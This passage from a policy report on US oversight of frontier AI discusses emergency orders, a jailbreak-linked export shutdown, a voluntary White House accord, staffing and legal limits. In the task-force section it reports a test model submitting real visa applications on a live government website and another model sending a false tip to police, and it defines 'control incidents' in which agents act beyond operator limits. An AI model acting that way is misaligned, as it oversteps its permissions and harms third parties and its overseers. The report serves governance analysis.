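Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the secretary has until 10 April to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, so the secretary would have only a few days to replace it with a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, so the suspension would run until mid-July. The secretary could renew it without limit, but each renewal would need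 a new finding based on current facts.

The developer could also ask the secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the secretary must lift an order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has passed.

A developer that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The hypothetical public company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so it could afford the fine for a single violation. The criminal penalty is a better deterrent, because anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which would stop a company from releasing the same system under another name.

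No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds, so a company might lose 45 days of business to a mistaken order without a judge reviewing it. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer. The secretary "may" act but never has to, so a verifier could refer a danger within 72 hours and get no response.

The bill also defines "imminent" loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. A secretary could therefore argue that the risk is present today even if the disaster might be years away. That reading would help an official who wanted to stop the virus model early, but it would also let a less careful official stop almost any powerful model. The sponsors could instead require a substantial chance of catastrophe within a stated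 period, such as six months.

The secretary would have to notify four congressional committees within three days of any order, but the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. So for up to 45 days, customers might know that a model was no longer available without knowing what danger had prompted the order or whether their own systems needed protection.

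### The export-control order of June 2026

The government has already taken frontier models offline without this procedure. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Claude Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The article links the order to a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

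Anthropic shut off both models for all customers because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains. American hospitals and banks therefore lost access too, although the order was about foreign access. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 in late June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

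Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" between Anthropic and the administration. De Mooy objects that customers learned without warning that the government could cut off an important supplier, with no published criteria and no defined way to restore the service. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint about procedure matches De Mooy's.

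An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could have been as sudden as the controls and could have lasted longer than their 18 days. But the secretary would have had to state a reason, set conditions for lifting the order and inform Congress, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing. The secretary could also have targeted the weak safeguard instead of the users' nationality.

The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another order like the one in June, because an administration could say it was acting to keep a technology from foreign rivals. A court would then have to decide whether fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

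### Whether to combine warning with the power to stop

Companies sometimes listen to a body that can only warn. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, although CAISI could not have ordered it to. But the fix was easy and protected OpenAI's own customers. A company would find it much easier to ignore a warning to delay the release of its most profitable model by three months, especially if a rival was about to release its own.

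A duty to reply can make a warning harder to ignore. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends a safety recommendation to the US transportation secretary, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days. An AI office could have a similar right to a written answer from developers, within a few days in urgent cases. A company that rejected a warning would leave a record that a court or legislature could read after an accident.

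The power to stop work may make developers less candid, as the fear of fines does. O'Brien and colleagues point out that researchers may also fear prosecution. For instance, a tester who showed that a model could work out nuclear secrets might break the laws protecting them. When they compared possible homes for the coordinator, O'Brien and colleagues saw an advantage in the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) because its parent agency is not a regulator, so companies might have fewer concerns about reporting to it.

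Giving an office the power to stop work can leave the public worse off if it makes companies share less information. Suppose an office that can only warn hears about 90 percent of grave dangers and developers act on half of its warnings, so it deals with 45 percent of the dangers. An office that can also stop work gets a response to 90 percent of the dangers it hears about, so it does better as long as it hears about more than half of them. If companies become so guarded that it hears about only 40 percent, it deals with 36 percent.

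Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but a body with the power to stop work probably loses less information where reporting is compulsory and officials can check it. A developer that must hand over its logs cannot easily hide what they contain. The power is more likely to discourage people from volunteering information, such as an engineer's early suspicion or a near miss that falls outside the legal definition.

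Separating the two jobs, as aviation does, could preserve more of that information. The FRONTIER Act separates them on paper, since the Under Secretary receives the reports and the Secretary issues the orders. But the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and they work in the same department, so developers may see little difference between them.

The safe harbour in Moran's bill has an exception that lets officials use a developer's report to respond to a danger. The exception is necessary because otherwise a developer could report a model that was about to cause a disaster, and officials couldn't use the report to stop it. But it also means no developer can be sure its report won't lead to a shutdown. Officials can reduce that fear by publishing the kinds of danger that would lead them to seek an order, and by being more lenient with developers that report early and fix the problem than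 with those they have to catch.

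## Legal basis, staff, independence and secrecy

A monitoring office that does its job well will sometimes embarrass a powerful company or the government that employs it, and either may then want to get rid of the office. How easily they could do that depends mostly on the office's legal basis, which can be anything from a department's memo to a statute that gives the office its own source of money.

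### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, and it began work in February 2022. Its members, government officials and specialists from private companies, studied major hacking incidents and recommended changes. The board published three reports in a little over two years, covering a flaw in the widely used free software Log4j, the young hackers who called themselves Lapsus$, and the theft of officials' email from Microsoft.

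In late 2024 the board began a bigger investigation, into a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon that had entered the networks of several American telephone companies. When President Trump took office in January 2025, the acting head of Homeland Security issued a memo ending the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including this board. He cited misuse of resources. The memo ended the investigation before the board could finish it, but because it covered all the committees, it is not evidence that anyone was trying to stop the investigation.

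One memo was enough to end the board because the board rested on an executive order. In 2023, the department had asked Congress to make the board permanent by law and give it a limited power to subpoena evidence, but Congress did not pass such a law. Executive Order 14110's reporting duties ended in a similar way when Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes.

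A statute would have kept the board in existence, so new members could have taken over the case. The board could also have protected its work by publishing interim findings or by regularly giving copies of its evidence to a congressional committee. An AI office that investigates for months at a time should probably do both.

### What a statute can still protect

| Protection | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
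|---|---|---|
| A statute that creates the office | A president or department abolishing it alone | The president leaves its posts empty, or Congress repeals the law |
| Fees from developers instead of a yearly budget | Closure because Congress did not pass a budget | Congress lowers the fees |
| Career staff who may publish without the head's approval | Silence while the head's post is empty | A department cuts or reassigns the staff |
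| Fixed dates for reports to Congress | Quiet neglect | Reports arrive late or contain little |
| A head whom the president can dismiss only for misconduct | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Courts no longer allow this for most federal agency heads |

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board by statute to review counterterrorism programmes. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving it with one member, too few to take most formal decisions. Independent funding can also be cut. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its budget from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024, but a year later Congress cut the maximum the bureau can draw by nearly half.

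The U.S. Supreme Court removed another protection on 29 June in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Since 1935 Congress had been able to create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The justices ruled six to three that Congress may not restrict such dismissals, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) explains that the ruling covers principal officers, the most senior federal officials, even when they sit on a commission with several members.

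The president could probably dismiss the head of an AI office at any time if the office demanded logs and investigated break-ins. Government lawyers in the case counted the FTC's authority to investigate possible violations among its executive powers, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* adds that the majority derived the president's power from the basic structure of the Constitution, not from anything peculiar to the FTC. An office that only collected information and issued warnings might still argue that the ruling did not apply to it, though this would be risky. Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the Court as saying that it had no "occasion today to define the bounds" of executive power, because the FTC's work was so clearly within them. The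 members of the National Transportation Safety Board, the model for several AI proposals, may also have lost their protection from dismissal.

Congress could not avoid the problem by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. In a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the country's long tradition of independent monetary policy. But Jones Day notes that the Court barred Congress from giving the Federal Reserve regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

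The ruling did not settle whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants from removal. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary, which suggests that the Under Secretary would be a lower-ranking officer. Congress could try to protect that post, but the Under Secretary would write binding rules, and earlier decisions upheld protection for such officers mainly when their duties were limited. Protecting the technical staff, who would carry out tests and draft findings, is safer.

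Another possibility is an office of Congress like the GAO, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court accepted that officials chosen by Congress may investigate and inform, but not enforce the law. That suits a body whose main task is to identify risks and warn about them. A committee of Congress could issue subpoenas on its behalf. The office would still depend on Congress for money. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than 20 years. The statute that created that office is still in force, but the office has no staff.

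The ruling concerns the president's powers, so it does not cover state offices. California could give the head of a specialist AI office a fixed term and protection from dismissal, as far as the state constitution allows. In Europe, the AI Office has statutory powers but is part of the Commission. The British institute is part of a government department, which could reorganise it without a vote in Parliament.

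Congress can make the dismissal of an executive-branch office's head more visible, even if it cannot forbid the dismissal. A law could require the president to give Congress the reasons 30 days in advance, as the law on inspectors general does. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025 without that notice. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A notice rule therefore works best when the office's deputies can keep publishing after the head has gone.

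### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

None of these protections covers the present federal arrangement, which rests on a voluntary agreement and a presidential task force. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and Trump has called it "morally binding".

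The companies promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls would monitor what models can do during training and use, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team would check that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and make sure that the company fixed any problems.

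Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies would instead meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

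The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to turn these promises into a system. Jay Clayton chairs it, and its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael of the Defense Department; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Fortune reported that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. The group also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

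| Date | Event or commitment |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | The president and six companies sign the accord |
| 15 October | The task force adopts its charter |
| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish voluntary guidance on incidents |
| 3 December | Officials and companies agree on milestones |
| 31 December | Each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and have announced how it will put its controls in place |
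| 31 January 2027 | Each company should have minimum internal standards, and its board committee should have reviewed compliance |
| 12 February 2027 | The task force's report is due, 120 days after it adopted the charter |

The White House's account of the December meeting, carried by CNA (2026), is cautiously worded. The companies "will aim to have" their board committees meet by the end of January. The timing is also awkward because an auditor hired in December would have to wait up to a month for the minimum standards, and the board might review compliance before the auditor had tested anything. The first reviews will therefore probably cover plans.

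The task force's report will cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days run from Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February.

### What the task force can see and compel

Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. The published commitments do not include giving the government a copy of the auditors' reports. The task force sees what companies choose to show it and whatever its members' own agencies can obtain.

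The task force has nevertheless told companies to disclose incidents. In October Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the practice page had failed to load. The task force's leaders responded that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Michael is designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. But the meeting where he was given the job did not cover new laws or rules, and the charter only raises the question of whether reporting should become compulsory.

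The guidance of 16 October is the most useful product so far. Its main new term is *control incident*, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* as an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator has set. An event counts even if it harms nobody outside the company, so the definition covers much that California's law leaves out. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends that companies keep logs that are hard to alter and find the root cause before restarting a system. It is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

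Hoefer gives an example of the delay that voluntary reporting allows. In July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A duty to report "immediately" would have helped little, because almost all of the delay came before the company knew.

Clayton says that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has no power of its own to demand documents, but some of its members do. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can demand documents and sue companies that deceive the public. If a company falsely announced that it had met the accord's terms, the FTC might treat that as deception. The Justice Department's separate Super Intelligence Task Force can prosecute crimes, and one of its leaders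 also wants it to press developers to maintain safeguards on how their systems behave, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

Supporters value the agreement's speed and breadth. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had accepted several layers of audit. A statute would have taken months at least, and the Senate's negotiations had just stalled. Clayton argues for candid conversation that informs the government without holding companies back. He has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk, which he knows from chairing the SEC.

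Representative Josh Gottheimer has asked whether the task force will produce real protections or only publicity. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Representative Trahan objects that the task force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. That objection is hard to answer, because the Cyber Safety Review Board had a firmer legal basis than the task force and still disappeared in a day.

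The task force might hand some of the work to industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers already have one, but by statute the SEC approves its rules and can overrule its decisions. Without such a supervisor, an AI version would be no different from the companies' regular meetings.

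Trump has also told the task force to make sure America keeps its lead in the technology. An agency that promotes an industry has a reason to play down bad news about it. The Atomic Energy Commission had this problem with nuclear power, and in 1974 Congress split it and gave the safety work to a new commission. A permanent AI monitor would likewise need to be separate from the officials who promote AI exports and investment.

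### Staff and pay

CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a few companies and that the government was trying to catch up. A monitoring office needs people who can read training logs, test a model for hacking skills or judge a laboratory protocol. It also needs lawyers who understand confidentiality and duty officers who can write a clear warning at any hour, and few people can do more than one of these jobs.

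| Body | Published size |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, 40 of them on AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, by its own account |
| CAISI | No headcount apparently published; Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024 |
| California Governor's Office of Emergency Services | No figure apparently published for its frontier AI work |

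Offices that receive warnings need staff too. CISA, which would lead on hacking risks under O'Brien and colleagues' scheme, has lost around 1,000 workers. In *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*, Starks (2026) reported in September on a bill that would order the agency to work out what staff it needs. Federal hiring has been slow. Washington Technology reported that the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that began in December 2025, had brought in ten people by June.

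Pay is an obstacle to hiring. The ordinary federal scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Leading AI companies advertise basic salaries above $300,000 for experienced researchers, and the shares they offer can be worth more than the salary. Congress has let the SEC and the banking regulators use higher pay scales, and it could do the same for an office that monitors AI developers. Paying 100 specialists $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, which fees on the largest developers could easily cover.

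Delays in hiring can matter as much as pay. Suppose specialists stay for two years on average, and the office takes six months to fill each empty post. Each post is then empty for six months in every 30, so a fifth of the posts are empty at any time. If security clearances add another six months, a third are empty. The office could start recruits on unclassified work while they wait for clearance, or recruit for expected vacancies before anyone resigns.

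People with the right skills often come from the developers and go back to them. Several of the UK institute's senior technical staff had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025. Such moves bring in knowledge that officials could not easily get another way, but they also create the risk of capture described earlier for inspectors. Barring officials from their former employer's cases for a year or two would harm recruitment less than a long ban on industry jobs.

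Owning shares in a private AI company can also make it hard for an engineer to join the government, because federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that could affect their own investments, and shares in a private company are not easy to sell. Anthropic's planned stock market listing, mentioned in Hoefer's article, could make it easier for its former staff to sell their shares and join the government.

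### Protecting the filings

A store of every developer's filings would attract spies, and hackers have broken into similar government systems. In 2017 the SEC's chairman disclosed that hackers had broken into the system companies use to file financial reports. American prosecutors later charged people with trading on unpublished results taken from it. In January 2024 hackers entered a CISA system that held the security plans of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that they had copied the plans but could not rule out that they had seen them.

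Inspectors who read a sensitive file on the company's premises without copying it can still record its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different code. If the company later hands over the file in an investigation, the office can recalculate the hash to check whether the file has changed.

| Level | Examples | Readers | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
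| Public | Number and kinds of incidents, response times, advice to users | Anyone | Publish every quarter |
| Confidential | Incident logs, risk assessments, planned training runs | Named officials, and other agencies for a stated purpose | Store each developer's files separately and delete them on a schedule |
| Classified | Evidence from spies, or tests that reveal software flaws known to intelligence agencies | Cleared officials and the relevant committees of Congress | Keep on a separate network and write an unclassified summary |
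| Left with the company | Model weights, source code, complete training records | Inspectors on the premises | Record the location and the hash |

Officials should write the unclassified summary first. A hospital cannot act on a warning that its technicians aren't cleared to read, and officials who work under a director of national intelligence may get used to classifying information.

SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's public-records law: critical safety incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and reports from protected employees. Developers' frameworks and transparency reports remain public. There is a good case for the exemption, because a journalist's request could otherwise reveal an unrepaired flaw or an employee's identity. But the law sets no end date, so a report stays secret even five years after the developer has repaired the flaw it describes.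 The legislature could make reports public after three years unless the office gives a written reason to wait.

Hoefer notes that a candid report is also useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. This is a particular problem for the federal reporting system because the head of an enforcement agency is a vice chair of the task force. If Michael's system promises confidentiality, it should make clear whether Ferguson's staff may read the reports.

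The government would have to keep its promise of confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company may be entitled to compensation if officials reveal trade secrets it submitted under such a promise. A vague promise could therefore cost the government money, so the law should list in advance the facts that officials may publish in an emergency.

Secrecy also makes it difficult to tell a careful office from an idle one. At the December meeting, task force members and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The assessment may well be right, but a bank reading it cannot tell which discoveries officials examined or what they would count as a widespread threat. The secret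 review framework under Executive Order 14409 creates a similar doubt. An office could reduce these doubts by publishing its methods and counts, and by letting an inspector general and cleared congressional staff compare its public statements with the secret files.

### Compelled speech and inspections

Developers could challenge a monitoring law in court. One likely ground is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought such reports would force companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a rule that made online businesses assess the risk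 of exposing children to harmful material. xAI used the compelled-speech argument in December 2025, when it sued over a California law on disclosing training data.

A developer could argue on free-speech grounds that its assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion about a disputed question. This argument has some force against a requirement to publish long documents explaining a company's whole approach to danger, but much less against a requirement to report confidentially that an agent entered a hospital's network at a particular time. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have been more lenient toward laws that make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells. Regulators also routinely collect reports of aircraft faults and drug side effects. Some doubt remains because no appeals court appears to have ruled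 on SB 53's reporting duties.

Legislators can lower the legal risk by requiring developers to report facts and leaving the conclusions to officials. Developers could be asked how many systems an agent entered without permission, which safeguards failed, and what score the model achieved on a named test. The office could then decide whether the risk of a catastrophe had risen. Such answers are also easier to compare and check. A law could also put the duty to publish and the duty to file confidentially in separate sections, so that a court could strike down the first and leave the second.

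The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches may limit inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. A court would be unlikely to add frontier AI to the list, because it has been subject to specific American laws for only about a year.

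This would slow inspectors down but not stop them. They can get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime if they show a judge that they chose the company under a reasonable, neutral plan. Documents are easier to obtain. Since the 1940s, courts have generally enforced an agency's demand for documents if the agency has authority over the subject, the demand is clear enough and the documents are relevant. The company must be able to object before it faces a penalty.

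Suppose an employee tells the office on a Friday evening that a manager is deleting logs. The office could immediately order the company to preserve them, ask a judge for a warrant on Saturday and enter on Sunday, provided the law authorised the order and made a judge available at weekends. Inspectors stationed permanently at a company need a firmer legal basis. Nuclear plant operators accept them as a condition of their licences, but frontier developers have no licence, so resident inspectors would depend on the company's agreement or on a statute that let the company object in court.

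### If federal law displaces the state duties

If Congress required incident reports and forbade states to require them, every American report would depend on one federal law and one federal office. A court could strike down the federal duty, or Congress could decline to fund the office. At present, California's law would remain in force if federal reporting failed. New York's law takes effect in January, and Illinois's audits begin later.

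Federal pre-emption stops a state from enforcing a law but does not repeal it, so the law can usually take effect again once pre-emption ends. By then, though, California might have closed its reporting system and reassigned the staff who ran it.

The outcome would be worse if a court struck down the federal duty and left the pre-emption clause standing, because developers would not have to report to anyone in the United States. States could argue that the clause was invalid too. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court held that Congress may displace state laws by regulating private parties, but may not simply order states not to legislate. Developers could reply that the clause gives them a right to be free of state rules, which *Murphy* allows Congress to grant. The courts might take years to decide, and in a single year an AI capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

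Lack of money would cause a less noticeable failure. The federal duty would remain valid and companies might keep filing reports, but nobody would read them, and states could not collect their own. Courts would have no reason to revive the state laws, because the federal law would still be in force.

States also face pressure without any new statute. The Justice Department's task force has absorbed an earlier one and coordinates the department's civil lawsuits on AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Attorney General Pam Bondi created the earlier group in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. These challenges must rely on existing federal law or the Constitution, since an executive order cannot override a state statute by itself. Neither can the White House's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial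 Intelligence* (2026), which is only a proposal.

Trahan's floor pre-emption would avoid most of the danger by leaving stronger state duties in place. If Congress insists on replacing the state duties, it could end them only once the federal office is receiving reports and has filled most of its technical posts. They would resume automatically if a court suspended the federal duty or the office went 60 days without funds. The GAO could certify whether these conditions were met, so that the Commerce Department would not judge its own office. Companies would keep sending copies of their reports to the states, so that state officials had current files if they had to take over again.
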